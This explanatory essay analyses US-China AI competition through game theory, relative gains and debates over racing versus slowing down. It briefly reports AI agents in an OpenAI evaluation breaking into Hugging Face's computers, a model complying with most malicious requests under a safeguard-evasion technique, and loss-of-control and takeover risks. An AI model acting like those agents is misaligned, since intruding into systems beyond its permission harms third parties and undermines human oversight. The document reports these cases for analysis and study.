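# Zero-sum and positive-sum views of AI, and how a race between great powers raises risk

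## What makes a contest over AI zero-sum or positive-sum

Companies compete over artificial intelligence (AI), and so do states, above all the United States and China. People who write about this rivalry tend to see it as either zero-sum or positive-sum. In the zero-sum view, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the only sensible aim is to win. In the positive-sum view, some outcomes are better for both sides than other outcomes, so rivals have reason to look for them even while they compete. Both terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded it in 1944, and strategists soon applied it to nuclear weapons.

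### Payoffs, sums and equilibrium

A payoff is a number that shows how highly a player ranks an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* counts firms and countries as possible players, along with "a person, a bear, a bee". Payoffs reflect everything the player cares about, so a government that wants only to outrank its rival has different payoffs from one that wants to cure cancer, even if both face the same technology.

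In a payoff table, the rows are A's choices and the columns are B's. Each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's, where zero means no change from today. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

For a zero-sum game, take two AI companies that share a fixed pool of customers and can advertise for free:

| | B stays quiet | B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays quiet** | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
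| **A advertises** | +10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Each cell adds up to zero because A can win ten customers only if B loses ten. Any other fixed total would have the same effect, which is why game theorists also speak of constant-sum games.

For a positive-sum game, suppose two governments each choose a format in which their AI companies must report accidents. A's engineers wrote format X and B's wrote format Y. If both governments pick the same one, each can learn from the other's accidents:

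| | B picks X | B picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks X** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Both do better by matching than by not matching, though they disagree about which match is best.

In a negative-sum game the players lose more between them than they gain. Imagine two governments that are already sabotaging each other's data centers, the buildings full of chips on which AI runs:

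| | B stays limited | B goes all out |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays limited** | −2, −2 | −6, −1 |
| **A goes all out** | −1, −6 | −8, −8 |

Neither side can end up better off than it was at peace. But both strongly prefer the outcome in the top left cell to the one in the bottom right, so even here they have something to bargain over.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) treated pure conflict as a special case that would arise only in a war of extermination. Enemies who expect to survive share an interest in limiting the damage. He defined winning as gaining by one's own values, not as finishing ahead of the adversary. The idea is less obvious than it looks. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a former British defense minister who was then writing a book on disarmament, told him he had always thought of conflict and common interest as separate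 and had not realized that a single conflict could contain both.

Schelling applied the point beyond war. He stressed that almost all decisions involving several people mix conflicting and common interests, as the committee that awarded him a share of the 2005 economics Nobel Prize noted. Anthony Kelly's textbook on game theory places such "mixed-motive" games between zero-sum games and games of pure cooperation, where the players' payoffs are identical. Most real rivalries are mixed-motive games. A rivalry can be positive-sum even if the parties are not friends or do not split the gains fairly.

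Best responses and Nash equilibria help to predict what players will do. A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. In the accident-reporting table, if B picks X, A gets 4 from X and 0 from Y, so A's best response is X. If B picks Y, A gets 0 from X and 2 from Y, so A's best response is Y. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is playing a best response, so no player gains by changing alone. Both governments using X is an equilibrium, because A would lose four points by switching to Y, and B would lose two. Both using Y is also an equilibrium. The mismatched cells are not equilibria, since either government could gain by switching.

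John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium, as long as players may choose at random. An equilibrium is stable, but it may not be good for the players. In some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is worse for everyone than another they could have reached together. Other games have more than one equilibrium, so the two governments might settle on either of two outcomes, depending on what each expects of the other.

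### Commercial, technological and military races

A race is a contest that rewards finishing first, so each side's speed pushes the other to hurry. An arms race is a build-up of military power in which each side responds to the other's. An arms race can go on for decades without a finish line, and many races involve no weapons. Writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably, and they often fail to distinguish contests between companies from contests between states.

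OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, are in a commercial race for customers, engineers, chips and investors' money. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School of Public Policy, Cambridge, 2026) describes the leading companies as being in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share, and calls it tempting but misleading to project that fight onto countries. Even the companies' fight is not entirely zero-sum, because the market is growing and one company can gain customers without taking them from another. Buyers, whose gains are not counted in the companies' payoffs, also benefit from the competition.

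If states are in a race over AI at all, it is a technology race, and they stand to gain economic growth, scientific discovery, prestige and influence over technical standards. Economists call AI a general-purpose technology because, like electricity, it has uses across the whole economy, and gains of that sort spread. In *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'*, published by Nextgov in 2019, Justin Sherman gave the example of systems that predict cancer better, which would improve lives in both the United States and China whichever country built them. During Donald Trump's first term, Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* described another way both could gain, by pulling ahead of everyone else. It cited a forecast by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030 and that the two countries would capture 70 percent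 of it. Such a forecast is too uncertain to rely on heavily, but it shows how a race that looks zero-sum to the United States or China can look quite different to a country such as Indonesia.

The idea of an arms race fits military AI best. Autonomous weapons, tools for cyberattack and systems that might find an enemy's submarines are worth more to a state when its enemy has nothing to match them, so competition over them is closer to zero-sum. They also create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to feel safe make another feel less safe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon, but accept that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military applications.

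The same chips, models and engineers serve all these contests. A data center used to screen patients this year can be used to plan air strikes next year, and a foreign government cannot easily tell which it is being used for. Sherman quoted the MIT researcher R. David Edelman's warning that separating military from civilian uses of AI in export controls "may be impossible." So a state may respond to a rival's commercial progress as if it were a military build-up, and that response may itself look like a build-up to other states.

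Four groups of players matter most:

- The US government regulates the leading American companies, buys from them and controls the export of advanced chips.
- The Chinese government announced a plan in 2017 to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030. Whether it is racing toward anything beyond that is in dispute.
- The leading companies make many of the decisions about speed and safety themselves, and their payoffs are not those of their governments. A chipmaker that sells to both countries gains from trade that officials may regard as a danger.
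- The middle powers, as the Bennett School of Public Policy uses the term, are all the middle-income countries and members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich states, apart from the United States and China. They want access to AI without becoming hostages to a foreign supplier. Vietnam, for instance, combines a domestic champion and research on local-language models with foreign partnerships.

A table with two players called "the US" and "China" leaves out the last two groups. It also treats each government as one decision-maker, a simplification that suits some questions better than others.

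### Three ways for the contest to go wrong

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, risks being overtaken and dominated by its rival, triggering war or sabotage between states, and losing control of AI because safety was neglected. These outcomes have very different payoffs.

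Domination comes closest to being zero-sum. A state with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, could dictate terms to the rest. Even then, the winner's own citizens might not benefit. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. War and sabotage are negative-sum, as in the data-center table. One side may come out ahead of the other and still be worse off than if there had been no conflict.

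The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as an outcome in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. For that to happen, systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Competition particularly affects the setting, because companies under pressure may cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to build.

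In February 2026 those experts judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. The gap looked smaller after an incident that summer. During an OpenAI evaluation, the AI agents being tested (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is a statement from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly set up. In it, Bengio said that a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the system's developers or users intend), the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory." People halted the incident, so it was not loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, and the panel does not predict a severe case. Some experts consider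 human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

Whatever its probability, this outcome has no place in a zero-sum table. If every cell must add up to zero, a disaster for one side has to be a triumph for the other, and there is nowhere to write down a disaster for both. A little arithmetic shows how much that matters. Suppose the prize itself really is zero-sum, worth +10 to the winner and −10 to the loser. Now add a one-in-ten chance that the race ends in loss of control, at −100 for each. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives:

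- Winner: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1
- Loser: 0.9 × (−10) − 0.1 × 100 = −19

Both would have done better at zero, with no race. Yet finishing first is still 18 points better than finishing second, so each side has a reason to keep running if it expects the other to run. Bengio put the same thought to the UN Security Council in September 2026. In the words of Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, the threat was one that "none of its members would choose," while the companies "say they are locked in a race." (He chaired the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel as well, so these are not three independent voices, though many other experts stand behind the two documents.)

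The calculation depends on the probabilities and values assigned to each outcome. Someone who thinks loss of control has a one-in-a-million chance can ignore it and focus on the contest over the prize. A government that rates defeat at −90 instead of −10 might take the one-in-ten gamble rather than stand aside and let its rival win. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect some officials to reason the same way about AI.

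### Framing and payoffs

A framing is a way of describing the contest, while the payoffs are what the players would actually get. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is a framing, and it could be wrong about the payoffs even if it is popular and sincere. It may also be a poor guide to policy. The US government has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. They also find that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, at least in public.

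Describing AI as a race can still affect what governments do. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the language of an arms race has weakened international agreements, because governments that fear falling behind delay or weaken any firm limit. At the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, the binding commitment was to meet again, and the G7 countries made their reports on the risks of advanced models voluntary. These outcomes are suggestive, but summits produce vague declarations on many subjects, so it is hard to say how much the talk of a race contributed.

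The mechanism is easier to see in the accident-reporting game, where each player's best response depends on what it expects the other to do. A description that changes those expectations can change behavior even if every payoff in the table stays the same. If American officials keep announcing a race, Chinese officials may conclude that they need to race too, as Rendall and colleagues fear. American officials could then cite China's speed as proof that they had been right.

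Describing a contest as cooperative can also mislead. In 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that governments should not sponsor cyber-espionage for commercial gain, and other governments later adopted similar language. Within a few years, reports suggested that China had resumed the practice, as Brookings and Sherman both noted. The agreement described a common interest, but a country could still gain by stealing a rival's designs.

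## The values behind competing AI strategies

A change in values alone can turn one kind of game into another. In the earlier accident-reporting table, each government prefers its own format, but both gain by matching. Suppose each government now resents the other's success and counts each point the other gains as a loss of 0.6 points to itself. If both use format Y, A gains 2 and B gains 4, which A values at 2 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.4. A would rather keep format X, share nothing and get zero. B would likewise rather keep Y than match on X. In the only remaining equilibrium, each government keeps its own format and learns nothing from the other's accidents.

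### Relative gains

Political scientists debated this problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Many thought fear of cheating was the main obstacle to cooperation between states. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state may refuse even a deal that everyone will honor. No world government protects states from one another, so a state has to consider whether a partner that gains more now will be more dangerous later. This is a concern about relative gains, which are measured by how far ahead of a rival a state is rather than how well off it is.

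Duncan Snidal, writing in 1991, let a state care about both. It puts a weight of r on the gap between the two sides and the rest of the weight on its own gain:

U = (1 − r)V + r(V − W) = V − rW

A state values a deal at V − rW, where V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and r runs from 0 (indifferent to the rival) to 1 (interested only in the gap). If a deal gives the state 10 and its rival 15, its value to the state is 10 − 15r, so the state accepts only if r is below two thirds. If both states have r = 1, the deal is worth −5 to the state and +5 to its rival. The two values add up to zero for every other deal as well, however much wealth the technology creates, so the states are in a zero-sum contest.

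If r is below 1, a different division of the gains may make the deal acceptable to both sides. If they split the same 25 points evenly, each values its half at 12.5(1 − r), which is above zero. AI is harder to split than money because an algorithmic insight can't be divided, but governments can compensate each other with chips, market access or concessions on other issues.

Snidal's main point was that these worries weaken when there are more than two states. Suppose a state measures itself against the average of five others. If it gains 10 points from a deal with one of them, which gains 15, and the other four gain nothing, the average rises by only 3. The state's gain is then worth 10 − 3r, which is positive even at r = 1. A state that refuses such deals may also fall behind as the others make them with each other.

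It's unclear which of these cases fits AI. The United States and China are the only countries with companies near the frontier of AI capability, so their officials mostly measure themselves against each other, which is the case where relative gains matter most. But the chips and the machines that make them also come from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and a government that thinks only about its main rival may neglect countries it depends on.

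Robert Powell, also in 1991, objected to treating r as a preference. He argued that states want to be safe and prosperous, and that a rival's larger gains threaten them only if the rival can use those gains to attack without unacceptable losses. When war would be too destructive to be worth fighting, a state can let its partner gain more. So two officials with identical values can disagree about a deal because one thinks AI will let a state attack without heavy losses and the other thinks nuclear weapons will still deter an attack.

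### Would abundance weaken the motive to fight?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued since 2018 that AI could make fighting over shares of wealth much less attractive. If AI makes everyone's share enormous, seizing a neighbor's share would add little that is useful, and the fight would put one's own share at risk. He calls futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present "Paretotopian", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

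How well this works depends on how much a side values each extra unit of wealth. A side values resources logarithmically if every doubling is worth the same to it, and linearly if every additional unit is worth the same.

Suppose two sides each hold half of the world's resources and AI multiplies the total 1,000-fold. Call a side's present holdings 1. If it shares peacefully, it ends up with 1,000. If it fights, it is certain to win and its share rises from 50 to 90 percent, which gives it 1,800, except that there is a probability p that the fight destroys all the new wealth and leaves it where it started, at 1. It will fight if:

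- **Logarithmic:** (1 − p) × ln 1,800 + p × ln 1 > ln 1,000. Since ln 1 = 0, this gives p < 1 − 6.91/7.50, or about 8 percent.
- **Linear:** (1 − p) × 1,800 + p × 1 > 1,000. This gives p < 800/1,799, or about 44 percent.

With less growth, both sides accept more risk:

| Growth in total resources | Risk a logarithmic side accepts | Risk a linear side accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 46% | 62% |
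| 10-fold | 20% | 47% |
| 1,000-fold | 8% | 44% |

So Drexler's argument is strong for a side with logarithmic values and much weaker for one with linear values, whose figure hardly changes after the first tenfold increase. Most people's desire for private comforts probably flattens out even faster than a logarithm. But a movement that wants as many people as possible to live under its faith or constitution might be close to linear, as might a utilitarian who counts every additional happy life equally. Investors who spread their money across many companies can also be close to linear about any one of them. The argument is weaker still for a ruler who cares only about his share, because a failed fight leaves the split at 50–50 and he would therefore accept any risk short of certainty.

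Abundance also does less to reduce the fear of losing than the desire to win. Suppose a side with logarithmic utility expects its rival to take 90 percent if it doesn't resist. The remaining 10 percent would make it 200 times richer than it is today. It would still accept a risk of up to 1 − ln 200/ln 1,000, or about 23 percent, to get back to an equal share. That is nearly three times the risk it would accept to win. The calculation also assumes that it could keep its 10 percent, but a state 200 times richer than today is still vulnerable to a neighbor that is 1,800 times richer and has an army to match. Security and rank don't multiply with wealth, so Drexler's argument needs some arrangement that protects the smaller share.

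### American primacy and acceleration

In July 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in which President Trump wrote that national security required "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." The plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It proposes removing regulations, building data centers and selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications. It also calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. In Snidal's formula, the plan has a high r toward China and a low r toward customers, who are supposed to gain along with the seller.

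Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further in June 2026, calling America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" in an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). On that framing, any gain for China is bad, so r is 1 by definition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken a more mixed position. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said the lead was the reason Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails at all. On that view, the rivals can find positive-sum agreements, but only while one of them stays ahead.

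People who want to accelerate AI often support the same policies for a different reason. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives," because AI could cure people who would otherwise die. If what matters is how soon the technology arrives, accelerationists should be pleased when a Chinese laboratory moves faster, but few are that consistent. Andreessen, for example, also wants America and its allies to be strong.

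Delaying advanced AI would mean that some people die whom it could have saved, but their number has a rough upper limit. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. Even if advanced AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.75 percent of the people alive. If that year reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, the delay would still save lives on average. So the disagreement is more about how large the risk is and whether a year of extra work would reduce it than about how much people care about the sick.

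### China: shared benefit and self-reliance

Chinese leaders describe AI in positive-sum language. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping compared it to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily. *The Dialectics of AI Development and Governance Through the Metaphor of the Fine Horse* (Xinhua, 2026) added that a horse without reins may escape its rider. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

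The warnings became sharper in November. Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, wrote in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warned that in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and might even threaten human survival, and that no single country could handle such risks alone. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cited the China analyst Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet this authoritative had used stronger language about existential risk, but also noted that Qing Yuan did not call for slowing down and that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

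In the same essay, Qing Yuan complains about the United States without naming it, accusing "individual countries" of imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qiushi's *Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), an extract from the essay for a wider audience, calls for opposing any country that puts its own security above that of others. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there.

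Alongside this language, China is trying to become self-reliant in AI. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, says that all the major countries are competing for the commanding heights of AI, and that China develops its own low-cost technology and then opens it to the world. His examples are Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. He also says that such models strongly challenge companies that make money by keeping their models closed. The same release can therefore help a university in Kenya while hurting a competitor in California.

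There are reasons to doubt the official language. A country with fewer advanced chips benefits from rules against hoarding them, and saying that AI should stay under human control doesn't commit it to anything. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is hard to reconcile with the warnings in Qiushi. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, a guest article in the state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná (2026) argued that American restrictions strengthen China's push for self-reliance, and that China's progress then persuades Washington to restrict more. A state magazine has reasons to print that argument, but it would also follow from Powell's account, because a government that feels vulnerable puts more weight on relative gains, whatever it says in speeches.

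### Middle powers and humanity as a whole

Countries that can't win the contest worry mainly about depending on whoever does. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models and receive 91 percent of venture capital in the industry. Even the European Union is in a weak position. Zhou reports that only 13 percent of its companies use AI and that it has to import 60 percent of its AI chips from Nvidia. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI race is far from being over." The EU is setting up a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centers. It also uses models from several countries, including open Chinese ones, to avoid relying on a single American supplier.

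Sovereignty in this sense mostly means having alternative suppliers. A middle power may pay more for a slightly worse model so that no foreign government can cut off the AI its hospitals depend on. It gains from competition between the two leaders until they force it to choose a side, and it could be badly harmed by a war or a loss of control over AI that it did nothing to cause.

Other people reject the idea that the players should be countries. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post quoted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Snidal's formula can express this view too if r can fall to −1. Then U = V + W, so the deal worth 10 to us and 15 to them is worth 25, whoever gets the larger part. In a disaster for both sides, their losses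 are added together.

It's harder to say who should act for humanity. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the whole world and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. That independence would make the assembly's advice more credible to people who distrust both, but would also leave it with no obvious way to make an army or a company obey.

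### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic has given the fullest argument that democracies should get to powerful AI first. It competes with Chinese companies and would gain from restrictions on them, but its argument deserves an answer on its merits. The argument rests on the expectation that "powerful AI" is coming. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats his earlier definition of this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. He calls a data center full of such systems a "country of geniuses". In a January 2025 article, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, predicted AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most of science by 2027 and urged the incoming administration to secure "a historic advantage for the U.S.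 and the free world" (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025).

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains why he thinks it matters so much which country gets powerful AI first. If millions of artificial geniuses can work on strategy, weapons and intelligence, AI will probably become the main source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Powerful AI may also remove a limit on repression. As Anthropic argued in *2028* (2026), authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch, arrest and shoot other people, and those people sometimes refuse.

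The company described two possible worlds in 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models, and the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead. American AI is the backbone of the world economy, and Washington has leverage over Beijing on safety and trade. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese agencies adopt them faster, and cheap Chinese data centers spread through poorer countries. Anthropic warns in the paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. (In a separate statement on American AI leadership, Amodei himself warned against helping the Communist Party "win the race to the AI frontier.")

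To show what Chinese dominance would mean in practice, Anthropic points to facial recognition and the mass collection of biometric data in Xinjiang, exports of surveillance technology, and the Chinese military's purchases of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it first against American infrastructure.

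The concern about repression inside China is well founded, but an American lead in AI may do little to reduce that repression. A government can watch its citizens with models that are a year or two old. A 12- to 24-month lead would delay each improvement in Chinese surveillance by about that long, and would prevent it only if the lead also gave the United States some further influence over Beijing.

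Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that China would come to dominate other countries if it took the lead in AI models. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, challenges the claim that a military can field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years." Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. China also tends to adopt technologies slowly. It has strong cloud-computing companies, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. Ding points out that the internet didn't turn China, Russia or Iran into democracies, and he sees no reason to expect Chinese technology to turn other countries into dictatorships.

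Ding also mocked Anthropic's timetable, describing transformative AI as "always two years away from being two years away." That criticism now looks weaker than the rest of his article. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reported in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Still, faster progress in models is not enough by itself to retrain an army or build a drone factory. Ding's evidence comes from technologies that people had to install and learn to use, and it would be less relevant if AI could do much of that work itself. His one example from AI is a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand, and for a time had to spend every Friday cleaning up what the AI had produced. The example illustrates the problem well, but it is small, and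 such problems may not last.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Anthropic argues that a close contest makes companies release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate, and that a comfortable lead would relieve that pressure. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States is two years ahead, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making its systems safe. He added that this approach might be futile, and that American companies can coordinate because one law can bind them all, but the United States and China have no equivalent.

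The company also has evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When a US government center tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common technique for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about misuse, but they are much weaker evidence about loss of control, which depends on whether a system's own goals are dangerous, not on whether it refuses a criminal's request.

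By September 2026, Amodei wanted both a lead and a slowdown. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

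In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, but Anthropic estimated in May that American models were "at least several months" ahead. If the lead were six months, and American companies took an extra 12 while Chinese companies took none, China would end up six months ahead. A slowdown that long would therefore require a much larger lead or a Chinese slowdown as well, and measures that widen the lead may make China less willing to cooperate.

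That was roughly Beijing's answer. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof of American "technological hegemony." Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits pacing will need China's cooperation but also asks for restrictions to slow China down. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) objected from the opposite side to slowing down at all.

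One point in Amodei's favor is that if Chinese laboratories rely as heavily on copying American models as Anthropic says they do, slower American progress would give them less to copy and slow them down too. A month of American caution would then shorten the American lead by less than a month. Anthropic can't easily use this point to argue for more speed, though, and nobody has measured the size of the effect.

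Ding is not convinced that a large lead is safer. A lead gives the leading country time, but that country still has to use the time for safety. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, so without a limit that binds every competitor at once, they could use the time to beat domestic rivals instead. Amodei's second step is meant to address this, though he concedes that parts of it are legally difficult.

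### Who would restrain the winner?

A lead big enough to protect democracies from domination might also let them dominate everyone else. Amodei takes at least the domestic side of this risk seriously. In the June essay, he writes that AI will soon be so capable that he worries it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies." He wants Congress to ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and to stop the government from buying bulk data about Americans for surveillance. He also suggests that a court or a legal review panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes him describing AI companies like his own as "the next tier of risk," because they control large data centers and can influence many millions of users.

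These are sensible proposals, but most of them would have to be law before the danger arrived. Anthropic fears a government in Beijing that no longer needs obedient people, but the same mechanism would work just as well in Washington. Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, doubts that the industry can provide the missing restraint. He points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that bank supervisors, the model for Amodei's outside evaluators, are effective only because serious government penalties back them. He also notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei, who proposes slowing the race, runs the company that is winning it. Amodei's call for governments to require evaluators at every frontier company partly answers Karpf's objection, provided that governments act.

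Abroad, the winner would face even fewer limits. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips, defenses and economic benefits and make it "less and less attractive to be outside." He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but the founding members would set the entry conditions, and later members would have little to bargain with. Anthropic says it respects the Chinese people and hopes for peaceful relations. A Chinese official would want to know what could hold the United States to that hope once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Elections and courts might, but they are accountable to Americans. A government that can't get a better guarantee has reason to act before the lead becomes permanent, and Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American advantage could look to China "like a closing window."

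Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but he asks what the lead would be in, since the country with the best model may not have the most factories, engineers or energy. He also thinks Amodei describes two different futures in one essay. In the discussion of safety, AI may escape human control within a few years, but in the discussion of China, the same systems obey whichever government owns them. Amodei could reply that a careful leader is more likely to keep control than a careless one, which is why he wants both the lead and the slowdown. But if the slowdown fails, the country that finishes first may have the least time to find out whether its systems will obey.

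## Is AI a prize that only one side can win?

Amodei's argument for a lead and China's fear of one both rest on the assumption that whoever builds very advanced AI first can use it to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the paper on the triple risk of a race, examine this assumption in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination."

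A small head start leads to that position only if four things happen:

1. AI makes AI research faster.
2. The leader gains more from this than its rivals do, so its lead widens.
3. The lead turns into military or economic power.
4. Rivals fail to copy the leader, catch up or retaliate in time.

If any of these steps fails, finishing first brings a temporary benefit instead of lasting control. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give all of them together a 24 percent chance. That is enough to frighten a defense ministry, though it doesn't make lasting control a settled outcome.

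### AI is already speeding up AI research

The best evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

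The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the past year brought roughly two years of progress at the old rate. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of those versions fit the data about equally well. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later growth look faster than it was.

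Outsiders cannot check the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers." If Anthropic is right about that, rivals can catch up partly by learning what the leader did. METR also did not test the unreleased models itself. In August, Anthropic privately estimated the acceleration at just below twofold, though it thought that number more likely too high than too low.

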